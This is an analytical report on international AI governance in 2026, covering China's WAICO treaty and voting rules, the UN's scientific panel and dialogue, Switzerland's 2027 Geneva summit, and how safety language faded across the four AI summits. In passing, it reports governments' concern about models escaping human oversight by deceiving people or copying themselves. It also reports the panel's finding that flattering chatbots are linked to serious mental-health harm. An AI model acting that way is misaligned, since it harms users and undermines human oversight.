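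Representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) calls WAICO an "independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July, most of them through ambassadors or ministers in meetings with Chinese officials. WAICO had 38 members by mid-August.

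SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, names the first 37:

| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia, with Russia | Russia, Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, China, Pakistan, Oman, Myanmar, Laos, Cambodia, Malaysia, Indonesia | Iran, Vietnam, Brunei |
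| Africa | South Africa, Lesotho, Mozambique, Zambia, Kenya, Ethiopia, Congo (Brazzaville), Cameroon, Senegal, Algeria | Tanzania, Sudan, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

These countries have roughly two-fifths of the world's people, less than the Chinese estimate of nearly half that SESEC reports. China alone accounts for more than two-fifths of their combined population.

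None of the 37 members belongs to the EU, and none has hosted an AI summit or will host the next one. The United States, Japan and India are not members, nor are Singapore and the Philippines, the two South-East Asian countries that had joined the American-led Pax Silica by July. But not every member has aligned itself exclusively with China. Kenya helped found the French platform for public-interest AI, and Brazil signed five months after President Lula told the New Delhi summit that no other body could replace the UN.

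### What WAICO can do

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has gone through the agreement article by article. WAICO may deal only with civilian AI. Its members want it to help countries build skills, to coordinate their strategies, rules and technical standards, to encourage open-source development and to match suppliers of AI with buyers. Its basic rules are these:

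| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Membership | Open to every state, with no conditions named; the Council approves applications |
| Organs | A Council of the members, which takes the decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out |
| Chair | The Council elects one at its yearly session, with regard to fair geographical distribution |
| Quorum | Two-thirds of all members |
| Decisions | By consensus; if that fails, by two-thirds of the members present and voting |
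| Entry into force | After three ratifications |
| Withdrawal | At least one year's notice, with contributions paid |

Magliveras describes no veto or weighted voting, so China formally has one vote among 38 and can be outvoted. In this respect, the promise of equal membership is real. The summits give participants no such protection, because there are no voting rules and the host runs the meeting.

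The low thresholds could still let a few states decide. With 29 members, a quorum is 20, and if all 20 vote, 14 can carry a decision. With only the three members needed to start, two make a quorum and both must agree. Magliveras gives the minimum votes as 13 and one, which would be enough only if a member present abstains. His worry holds either way. If few governments ratify, an organisation with "World" in its name could begin as an arrangement between two or three of them.

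China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (Cao and Sun, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry confirmed three days later that China was the first to ratify. The agreement needed two more ratifications before it could take effect, so the organisation that the 38 governments had signed up to did not yet legally exist.

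Members will pay yearly contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for postal services. The Union sorts its members into ten classes, with an additional class for the poorest, so small states can pay less and still have an equal vote. The Council may also consider how developed a country is and what it can afford. WAICO may also earn money from joint projects and accept gifts from governments, companies and individuals. The Council must approve each gift, and none may distort the organisation's purposes. Chinese AI firms have an obvious interest in giving, so this safeguard will depend on how closely the Council examines gifts. The rules don't settle how large the budget will be or how much of it China will pay. If WAICO relies on China, its host, for most of its money, other members may find it hard to outvote China.

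Magliveras thinks WAICO might one day adopt legally binding principles, but none of the functions he lists expressly empowers it to bind its members, inspect their laboratories or stop a model's release. Coordinating standards could still matter a great deal, because if 38 governments test and buy AI to the same specification, companies will build to it whether or not the law requires it.

### Inside or outside the United Nations

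China wants the UN to lead on AI governance, but it has founded an organisation, WAICO, that is not part of the UN. *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (China Economic Review, 2026), which summarises the Chinese business outlet Caixin, describes WAICO as a push to shape technology governance "outside the United Nations system".

In the agreement, the members say they will promote convergence with the UN's work on AI. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, attended the signing. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative and said that "every nation needs a seat at the table". His attendance suggests that he did not regard WAICO as a threat, but it does not give the organisation a UN mandate.

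The two positions are compatible if members use WAICO to agree on proposals and then take them to the UN, where they would form a large bloc. Magliveras cites a suggestion that China intends this. He thinks that regulating AI worldwide is properly the UN's job and that the UN's slowness encourages newcomers to take it over. But a country such as Kenya has few officials who understand AI, and each meeting they attend in Shanghai leaves them less time for other work.

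### The APEC year and the invitation to Washington

China chaired APEC in 2026, so it could host a meeting that the United States would attend. On 24 July, a week after the WAICO launch, it hosted a forum on AI in Chengdu, where participants promised to exchange experience, encourage training and ease the flow of data across borders. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *APEC人工智能高级别论坛关于促进亚太地区人工智能发展的声明* (2026) contains their bilingual statement.

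They did not mention WAICO, the UN or sovereignty. They praised "market-oriented and innovation-driven approaches" and encouraged support for open-source models with strong security. The English and Chinese versions differ in tone. The English text always uses "security" and never "safety", while the Chinese word *anquan* covers both, so a Chinese reader can take the same sentence as a call to put safety first. The forum's theme includes the word "inclusive" in Chinese, but the English version says "for Good and for All" instead. APEC works by consensus, and to get a text at all, China seems to have accepted wording that American officials could comfortably endorse.

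The leaders met in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization* reports that just before the summit Xie Feng, China's ambassador to the United States, wrote in the *People's Daily* that China would welcome the United States as a member of WAICO and that the two powers could compete and cooperate at once. The offer was consistent with membership open to all, and it carried little risk for China. The American delegation had rejected global governance of AI outright in New Delhi nine months earlier, and ChinaTechNews reported in August that Washington was drafting a letter to tell 35 countries they could not belong to both camps. If the United States declined, as these positions suggested it would, China would look more open, and if it joined, it would be one of 39 members in an organisation based in Shanghai.

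Chen Xu, who chaired the APEC officials' talks, told reporters that members had reached an important consensus on AI, but he gave no details (Stan, 2026, *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China's Chen Xu says*). The leaders then adopted the Shenzhen Outlook, which *APEC Leaders Adopt Shenzhen Outlook on Trade Digitalization, Supply Chains, AI* (City News Service, 2026) describes as a four-year roadmap for digital trade, AI governance and supply chains. The Outlook is voluntary, and the specific plans the article lists concern paperless customs, retraining and consumer privacy more than AI itself. China's year as chair kept AI on the agenda of a body that includes its main rival, but did not win that body's support for WAICO.

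### What China stands to gain

WAICO could help Chinese companies find customers. Its treaty includes matching supply with demand, and China has by far the largest AI industry of any member, worth over 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175 billion) in 2025, according to Xinhua. Many of the sellers that WAICO introduces to buyers will therefore probably be Chinese. The Shanghai conference already does something similar. China Daily's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) reports that visitors in July 2026 said they intended to make $3 billion of purchases there, a quarter more than the year before.

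Financial Express' *What is WAICO?* cites analysts who told Reuters they expect China to gain influence by offering cheap models that anyone can download and run. Nobody abroad can switch off a downloaded copy, which makes the offer attractive to a government that saw Washington cut off foreign users of Fable 5 in June. A government that used Chinese cloud services or needed spare parts for a Chinese-built data centre would still depend on its supplier.

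China also gains standing. Xi called WAICO an answer to the call of the Global South and promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars over five years. Even if all of them went to China's 37 fellow members, each would get about 27 places a year. That might help a small regulator, but it would only modestly narrow the worldwide gap in skills.

Of China's arguments, the one against export controls has the most powerful target, the United States, and has so far achieved the least. If dozens of governments call the controls discriminatory, the controls do more damage to US diplomatic relations, but WAICO cannot lift them. Three of the five countries in the US Department of Commerce's new rule on chip licences (Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil) are WAICO members. There is no evidence that membership influenced the choice of countries, but the rule gives those three governments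 a grievance that closely matches China's argument.

### Is inclusion a cover for influence?

Critics suspect that talk of inclusion serves these interests and that poorer members will end up with Chinese technology and rules that suit it. SESEC compares WAICO with the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad, and leaves open whether the result will be "genuine pluralism or de facto adoption of Chinese-led standards". Most members have little AI expertise and may accept a Chinese draft because they have nobody to write another.

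China's defenders can reply that every host pursues its own interests. Sunak promised that a reputation for safety would bring jobs, Macron used his summit to attract data centres, and Modi presented India as a natural hub for cheap AI. American officials took an export programme to New Delhi. If self-interest discredits an offer of inclusion, it discredits all of these countries' offers, and leaves countries without computing power no one to deal with.

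The reply is fair about motives but does not address the worry about lasting control. Britain, France and India each had the host's advantages for one summit and then passed them on, while WAICO's headquarters will stay in Shanghai. On the other hand, no summit has given its guests a vote. Much depends on who runs the Secretariat, who pays for it, and whether suppliers from outside China get equal treatment on the matching platform, all of which the members have yet to decide. The best evidence that members are equal in practice would come if the Council at some point outvoted China.

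## The United Nations and Switzerland: a permanent process open to every state

WAICO promises its members one vote each, but 193 states already have that in the UN General Assembly. The argument for a UN process is that countries affected by AI should have a say in its rules. In *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release carried by EIN Presswire, the UN argued that countries with advanced AI industries had shaped most of the existing rules, while those "most exposed to AI's consequences" had the least say. A government with no AI developers on its territory has little control over those abroad, but its citizens can still lose work to foreign models or read propaganda those models produce.

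The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to UN figures cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The other countries, which share the remaining 10% or so, need the host's invitation to attend a summit but can take part in the UN process without one.

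Supporters also expect the UN to provide the continuity that rotating hosts cannot. The UN has permanent staff and a calendar, so a country can raise the same problem year after year. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) gives the example of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which governments founded in 1944. ICAO replaced a patchwork of national rules with a common framework, and accident rates later fell sharply.

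### A Panel of scientists and a Dialogue of governments

In the Global Digital Compact, UN members promised a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI. They settled the details in August 2025 in the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which they adopted without a vote.

| | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Global Dialogue on AI Governance |
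|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity for three years | All UN members, with companies, researchers and civil society |
| Task | Review existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts | Discuss cooperation for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York |
| Result | A yearly report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", plus short briefs | A summary written by two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country |
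| Excluded | Military AI | Military AI |

Neither body can make rules, inspect a laboratory or stop a model's release. The Dialogue's co-chairs do not need governments to approve their summary, but in 2027 they must also consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities, which will be harder.

More than 2,600 people applied for the Panel's 40 places. Two UN agencies and the UN's digital technology office reviewed the candidates, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. He then proposed a list, which the General Assembly had to approve. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, UN employees cannot serve, and all members must disclose conflicts of interest. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio of Canada, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the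 Philippines.

The Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, after the United States asked for a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that the American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, not "regulate or stifle" technologies that she said would decide economic and strategic competition.

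The two bodies can only report and discuss, so the charge of regulation is inaccurate. Governments could later base binding rules on the Panel's findings, and the United States may fear this, but its representative did not make that argument. The United States had also let the founding resolution pass six months earlier. It could have asked for a vote and opposed the resolution, as it did at the same meeting on an unrelated text, where it cast the only vote against.

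Paraguay also voted against the list, and the UN's account of the meeting gives no reason for its vote. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the expert nominated by Russia, saying that this person helped to run a leading state-owned bank. The other 72 members did not vote.

Governments also used the meeting to tell the Panel what they wanted from it. China asked it to treat capacity-building, meaning help with skills and infrastructure, as a "core issue". Britain asked the members to publish how they would use evidence and handle disagreements. Governments therefore pursue national agendas at the UN too, but no single government there chooses the theme and the guests.

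### What the Panel and the first Dialogue produced

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, after only three months' work. The report's central warning, according to its web page, is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. The members also say that governments need evidence before they act, but that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late. Tanner and colleagues highlight an estimate that the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the agents lag behind. The Panel also documented links between chatbots that flatter their users and severe harm to mental health.

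Bengio was blunter, saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Less than five months earlier, governments in New Delhi had endorsed a declaration that did not contain the word "risk". The scientists had more freedom because the resolution does not require governments to approve their wording, whereas governments must approve the main summaries of the UN's climate panel.

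The co-chairs declined to recommend policies, arguing that doing so would politicise the evidence. That probably protects the Panel, but it leaves governments with an account of the problems and no advice on how to address them. Tanner and colleagues also cite a critique by Tucker, Dignum and others, who argue that the report does not establish the Panel's independence.

The Dialogue followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants, while *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives over 170 countries and over 4,200 participants. All 193 UN members were entitled to take part, but Tanner and colleagues overstate attendance when they say that all of them did. The United States sent an adviser from the White House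 science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

In the consultations beforehand, more than 1,500 organisations and individuals sent written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). The people who write to the UN are not a representative sample of the public, but the result suggests that giving every government an equal voice would move the agenda towards access to AI.

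At the opening, Guterres proposed a pledge on child safety and asked for all AI data centres to run on renewable energy by 2030. The co-chairs' conclusions were much more general. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of "emerging convergence":

- AI has great promise as well as risks, and countries need the capacity to use it as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills call for investment and cooperation.
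- Human rights, and children in particular, need protection.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to meet.

The list includes no funding, deadlines or obligations. Only its last point would trouble a government that had rejected global governance. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) makes the result sound firmer than it was, since participants could call for such a system but could not adopt one.

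### Switzerland's plan for June 2027

The UN Dialogue moves to New York in May 2027. The Swiss government, not the UN, will host the fifth AI summit, in Geneva on 21 and 22 June that year. The summit therefore continues the system of rotating hosts that supporters of a UN process want to improve on.

The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities under the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust". They are AI as a source of prosperity "for all" and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the particle physics laboratory CERN, will coordinate the preparations, attract senior participants and encourage initiatives that last beyond the summit. In the months before the summit, a series of events called "Road to Geneva" will be open to governments, businesses, researchers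 and civil society.

The main event is expected to cost about 6 million Swiss francs. To save money, Switzerland will not hold a meeting of heads of state and government, according to Blick's *Genève recevra le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027*. This may leave more time for detailed work, but the summit will lose some of the prestige that helped earlier hosts get promises from companies.

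The government also expects private companies to help pay. It says sponsors will not influence the summit's direction, agenda or political outcomes, but its announcement gives no way to check this. The UN resolution is stricter on this point because it requires voluntary contributions to the Panel and the Dialogue to be public.

Geneva already hosts AI for Good, a yearly meeting run by the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU) with the Swiss government as co-convener. The UN timed its first Dialogue to run alongside the 2026 edition. The Swiss minister Albert Rösti announced the summit's dates at AI for Good, according to digitalswitzerland's *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027*. Switzerland can therefore build the summit on a gathering that many of the same officials and executives attend.

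Rösti has been as open about the national interest as Sunak and Macron were. In Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026), he says the most important aim is to show that Switzerland offers the best conditions for investing in AI projects. He also wants to showcase Swiss companies. In November 2025, Switzerland Global Enterprise's *Switzerland plans AI summit in Geneva in 2027* (2025) reported that one focus would be human rights. The two priorities announced the following August do not explicitly include human rights, although "trustworthy" use could cover them.

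The summit also matters to Geneva's standing as a centre of diplomacy. In New Delhi, where he announced the summit, Swiss president Guy Parmelin called Geneva "the epicentre of multilateralism". By July 2025, the Swiss government had approved 269 million francs to strengthen that role, about 45 times the summit's budget, according to Digital Watch's *Welcome address* (2025). In May that year, UN staff in Geneva had demonstrated against deep funding cuts. A prominent role in AI would help the city replace some of the diplomatic work it is losing.

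Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit. Parmelin said he looked forward to working with the Emirates, but they are free to choose a different theme.

### Slow and vague, or narrow and unrepresentative

Critics of universal bodies say that they move slowly and settle for language nobody could oppose, and the first Dialogue partly supports this criticism. At a Brookings discussion later that month, some participants found the talks "abstract and high-level", though others saw them as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance.

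The complaint about speed is at least as strong. UN members agreed to create the Panel in September 2024 and received its first report 22 months later. If the Panel's estimate of progress is right, the tasks that AI agents can handle doubled in size three to five times during those months. The summits moved faster, with companies making their commitments in Seoul only six months after Bletchley.

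Vague language also appears outside the UN. The 28 countries at Bletchley set no risk threshold either. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that states keep control of decisions across existing AI initiatives, large and small, and produce mainly "soft law", which is not legally binding. Only a comparison of texts from large and small meetings can show whether larger meetings agree on less.

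Defenders of the UN reply that a small club lacks legitimacy. Countries that had no part in writing a rule have less reason to enforce it, and some will suspect that it protects the leading companies. A developer or a criminal could then work from a country that ignores the rule. But legitimacy alone does not produce results. ICAO sets aviation standards under a treaty, while the Panel and the Dialogue have no comparable powers. Finlay also cites CERN as a model of shared science, but CERN began as a group of European states, so its success is better evidence for a core of capable states than for universal membership.

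The UN process is not yet permanent either. The resolution sets locations for only two Dialogues, in 2026 and 2027. The General Assembly may decide whether the Dialogue and the Panel should continue when it reviews the Global Digital Compact. Tanner and colleagues place that review in May 2027, alongside the New York meeting, but the resolution assigns it to the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens that September. More than 500 of the written submissions asked for the process to continue. Until the review, the Secretary-General must staff the process "within existing resources". The UN has therefore not yet shown that it can provide the continuity its supporters promise.

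### Proposals for a middle course

The Oxford memo by Velasco and colleagues proposes a core group on advanced AI and a wider second track, aiming to combine a small group's focus with a larger group's legitimacy. A small team would stay on from one summit to the next to preserve continuity, and each host would add its own staff. The past, present and next hosts would plan together. Core members would vote on hosts two years ahead, with some rotation between regions, and officials would meet between summits to check on earlier promises. The organisers would also coordinate regularly with the UN.

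In *The AI Summit Series*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Velasco argues that the summits should keep the same subject. Ministers and chief executives cannot attend every meeting on AI, so they will skip one that repeats the work of the G7 or the OECD. Those who do attend cannot work seriously on five subjects at once. Promises on unrelated topics also become hard to track as they accumulate. She therefore recommends a three-to-five-year plan for the series, working groups that continue from one host to the next, and an agenda tied to the work of the AI safety institutes.

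The two proposals share a lead author, so they don't count as independent support for each other. The memo would give leading AI companies a place in the core track, possibly as observers, and two of its many authors work at Google DeepMind. Its suggested criteria for admitting countries to that track include AI capability and legal authority over leading developers. These would keep most African states in the second track, so the legitimacy problem would return inside the summit. Both texts also predate the Paris summit and the American rejection of global governance, and a core group on advanced AI would achieve little without the United States.

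Finlay suggests linking the safety institutes to the UN Panel without forming a new group. The institutes, which already work together as a network, would help the Panel decide what to measure and how. A few countries with the expertise could then test the models, and the Panel could share the findings with every government. The Panel's present rules already allow it to review the institutes' published research, but it would need the consent of governments and companies to see the institutes' confidential results.

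The summits have moved slightly towards the Oxford plan without adopting it. The Emirates will have had more than two years' notice, and Switzerland prepared its bid in close collaboration with India, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026). But Gianotti's appointment covers only one summit, and the Swiss priorities are far broader than advanced AI. Switzerland could still pass a small team and a list of unfulfilled promises on to the Emirates. That would cost little and need no UN vote, but neither government has announced such a plan.

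## Did host agendas and longer guest lists push safety aside?

Governments wrote at some length about severe risk from advanced AI in the texts from the first two summits and left it out of the texts from the next two. Critics blame hosts that changed the agenda to serve their own interests, or groups too large to agree on anything precise. The four texts show when the change happened, which helps in judging both complaints.

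### The texts side by side

The UK Government, the Australian Government, the Prime Minister of Canada and the Embassy of India in Belgrade each published at least one of these texts. For Seoul, the table uses the ministers' statement, which covers safety in more detail than the leaders' declaration.

| | Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
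|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risk | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "severe risks", including models that "evade human oversight" | None; only risks to "information integrity" | None; only "potential security aspects" |
| Testing of advanced models | "systems for safety testing" | "credible external evaluations" | None | None; only shared "tools, benchmarks and best practices" |
| Risk thresholds | None | A plan to "identify thresholds" | None | None |
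| Economic growth | "inclusive economic growth" | "AI industry ecosystems" | "industrial recovery and development" | "economic and social development" |
| Access and development | "address the development gap" | "bridging AI and digital divides" | "AI accessibility to reduce digital divides" | "affordability of and access to AI resources" |
| Sovereignty | Not named; policies may reflect "national circumstances" | Not named; "our respective jurisdictions" | Not named; countries "must have ownership" of their strategies | "respecting national sovereignty" |

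Growth and access appear in all four columns. The governments at Bletchley already wanted to help developing countries build AI capacity, and later hosts gave the subject far more room. *AI summitry growth beats safety*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, calls New Delhi the "culmination of a gradual shift". The summits' themes did shift gradually, but the passages on safety grew more detailed in Seoul before they disappeared.

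The ministers in Seoul named two severe risks. A model might help someone outside government obtain chemical or biological weapons, or it might escape human control by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They also planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the French summit. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a paper on possible AI institutions, called this a key next step for the summit series. Less than nine months later, the governments in Paris did not mention thresholds.

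The missing passages on severe risk and testing are better evidence of decline than the Paris wording on companies' safety commitments, which is commonly cited as a sign of it. eTrade for all emphasized that governments in Paris merely "noted" the commitments, but the leaders in Seoul used the same verb at the summit where the companies made them.

Even so, a declaration records only what governments were willing to sign. Although safety lost its place in the summit texts, governments kept working on it. Their safety institutes went on testing models, and the International AI Safety Report continued.

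### Three explanations

Hosts may have replaced safety with subjects that served them better. *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, published in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, accuses Macron of turning a safety summit into "a showcase for France's tech industry". The timing supports part of this charge. The leaders in Seoul already called the next meeting the "AI Action Summit", so France had chosen the new name almost six months before Trump won the American election.

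Velasco and colleagues suggest a less cynical reason for hosts to shift the agenda away from safety. They note that the first hosts had expertise in the safety of advanced AI, and that later hosts might not have as much. A government with few people who can test a frontier model may prefer to lead on a topic it understands better.

Another possibility is that larger groups can agree only on vaguer texts. Each additional government may object to a phrase, and a host that wants its signature will be tempted to drop the phrase. AFP's *AI summit statement delayed to ‘maximise’ signatories* reports that India held back the declaration for a day because, in Vaishnaw's words, "we are just trying to maximise the number". He had more than 70 signatories and hoped to pass 80. But the EU's copy of the draft shows that the wording was almost settled by then, so the delay added signatories without weakening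 the text further, and any serious dilution happened before that draft.

The guest-list explanation concerns the number of governments, not visitors. Only governments contributed to the Paris statement, according to DFRLab's *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts but limited opportunities* (2025). In New Delhi, the crowds arrived too late to weaken the text.

The agenda might also have shifted regardless of who hosted or how many attended. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk, attributes the turn from safety to innovation to technological, commercial and political forces acting together. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) cites two signs of the same turn outside the summits: Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute, and the EU scaled back a planned law on liability for harm caused by AI.

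Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment and attended all four summits, noticed a similar change of mood in Europe. In a podcast interview, Singh and Cuéllar's *From Bletchley Park to Delhi and What Comes Next* (2026), he recalls that Europeans increasingly recognised that the world saw them mainly as regulators, and says the French wanted a different future. If he is right, even a host with Britain's expertise might have struggled to maintain the 2023 agenda in 2025.

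### Why four summits cannot settle it

All three causes changed at about the same time. Biden was US president during the two summits whose texts covered safety in detail, and fewer than 30 countries endorsed each text. Trump was president during the other two, when at least 58 countries endorsed each text. The hosts changed from Britain and South Korea to France and India. *The Paris Summit*, from the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, introduces the shift with the words "Then came Trump and Paris", which name two of the causes.

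Separating the effect of the host's agenda from that of a longer guest list would require a large summit hosted by Britain or a small one hosted by France, both while Biden was president, and neither took place. Differences between the summits could also come from something particular to one meeting, such as China's absence from the Seoul texts.

The endorsements are also weak evidence of what governments wanted. Of the 28 countries that warned of catastrophic harm at Bletchley, 22 endorsed the Paris statement and 26 the New Delhi declaration. Most of these governments seem willing to endorse whatever the host proposes if it requires little of them. RUSI wrote that several participants in the Bletchley process besides the United States and Britain refused to sign in Paris. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye are missing from the Paris list, but that does not prove they refused.

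### What the exceptions reveal

Seoul is the best test of whether a wider theme alone pushes safety aside, because South Korea added innovation and inclusivity while the group of countries changed little. Of the 27 countries that endorsed the ministers' statement, 25 had also endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. The passages on safety became stronger, so a host can widen the theme without pushing safety aside.

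The kind of subject a host adds may matter. Velasco and colleagues distinguish a summit that covers both the benefits and dangers of advanced AI, as Seoul did, from one that also covers subjects not specific to advanced AI, as Paris did. A wider range of subjects brings in more technology companies and their existing disputes, for example over social media. But Seoul is an imperfect test of the host's influence, because Britain co-hosted and could defend what it had started.

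Two summits also let us compare groups of different sizes under the same host. On the second day at Bletchley, ten countries, the EU and ten companies backed a separate statement on testing, the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023). It went further on government tests before release than the declaration 28 countries had endorsed the day before. This suggests that smaller groups can agree on more, although China's exclusion could also explain the difference.

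In Seoul, by contrast, the larger group agreed on more detailed language about severe risks. The leaders of the same ten countries and the EU endorsed a declaration that does not mention severe risks or thresholds. A day later, ministers from 27 countries endorsed detailed passages on both. The comparison is imperfect because leaders often leave details to ministers. Still, the ministers' agreement shows that nearly 30 governments can agree on specific language about severe risk, though it is not known whether 90 could.

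A small group does not guarantee safety language either, because a group of any size will leave safety out if its most powerful members want to discuss something else. The American declaration on AI of June 2026 had 35 signatories, far fewer than the Paris statement, and does not mention safety. During the New Delhi summit, the United States and India also agreed on an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", according to Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement*.

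The United States endorsed the New Delhi Declaration after declining to endorse the Paris statement. The same president was in office both times, and the number of countries had grown by about half, so the size of the group clearly did not keep Washington away. The wording mattered more. "Voluntary" appears ten times in the New Delhi Declaration and once in the Paris statement. In the opinion piece *Global AI governance at a crossroads*, Nawar calls the two American decisions consistent because, in his view, the Paris text opened the way to constraints from above the national level.

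Even so, the American endorsement does not prove that India had to leave out severe risk to get it. Reuters reported that Washington gave no immediate reason for refusing to endorse the Paris text. RUSI mentions speculation that the reason was the language on diversity and inclusivity, while eTrade for all suspects it was the stronger role for the UN. Severe risk is very unlikely to have been the reason, because the Paris text did not discuss it. Kratsios scorned "speculative risks", so he would probably have resisted a passage like the one from Bletchley. He might have accepted a sentence on biological weapons, since his own government tests models for that danger.

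Britain's record is harder to explain from the texts alone. The Labour government refused to sign the Paris statement, saying it was unclear on governance and weak on national security. A year later it endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which is no better on either. Britain and the United States have made the same choice at every summit. Nearly every participant endorsed the first two sets of texts, so only the last two choices are useful evidence, but they fit the view that American politics affected what other governments would sign.

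American politics is a less convincing explanation for why safety disappeared from the Paris text. EU officials circulated a draft on 7 February 2025, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). Its safety paragraph is identical to the final one, so Vance's speech four days later did not change it. French negotiators could have softened an earlier version after Trump took office in January. But if they wanted to please Washington, it is odd that they kept "inclusive" and "sustainable" in the title and the promise of a UN dialogue in the text.

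France's choices are therefore the best-supported explanation for why the Paris summit moved away from severe risk. France had chosen its theme before the American election, and the Seoul summit had just shown that a wider agenda could still include severe risk. The change in Washington probably made it harder to bring the subject back afterwards, and India's wish for a long list of endorsers helps explain why its text is even vaguer. This is a judgement about likelihood, and an early French draft with a strong passage on severe risk, dated before Trump's victory, would count heavily against it.

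### The price of attendance or a trade fair

Some supporters of the summits think this trade-off is worthwhile. No treaty obliges any country to host, so a head of government needs a reason to spend time and money on the event. Isabella Wilkinson of Chatham House told Perrigo that the core issue is how to get countries and companies "around the same table" despite their rivalry. A few days of investment news may be a small concession if they persuade a president to host and chief executives to attend.

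Cuéllar argues more broadly that a global conversation about risk is impossible unless it takes seriously what different people stand to gain. His example is fossil fuels. People who were already comfortable might have seen them mainly as a business opportunity, but for many others they meant cheaper fertiliser, more food and the chance to leave the village where they were born. He believes AI could likewise matter most to people who will never have enough doctors. Research ICT Africa similarly welcomed the New Delhi summit for treating AI as a path to development and not only as a source of risk.

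Perrigo is less impressed, writing that the meetings in Paris and New Delhi worked "as much as a trade fair" and an advertisement for the host as a place for diplomacy. He reported from New Delhi that Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, said early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AI could match human abilities in general within five years. The deals had helped bring the people best placed to discuss the dangers to New Delhi, but the governments' declaration left those dangers out.

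If Velasco is right that ministers and executives will skip a summit that resembles their other meetings, a host that drops safety to hold a better trade fair could eventually lose its most important guests.

The need to reward hosts explains why national interests shape the summits, but not why those interests would replace safety. Britain sought jobs and prestige through safety. South Korea promoted its industry at a summit where ministers went further on severe risk than ministers at any other summit. What a host can gain from safety depends on what it has to offer. Britain had a new testing institute and Google DeepMind, while France had nuclear power and Mistral, and India had a vast market. Hosts like France and India will probably keep safety on the agenda only if other participants insist on it.

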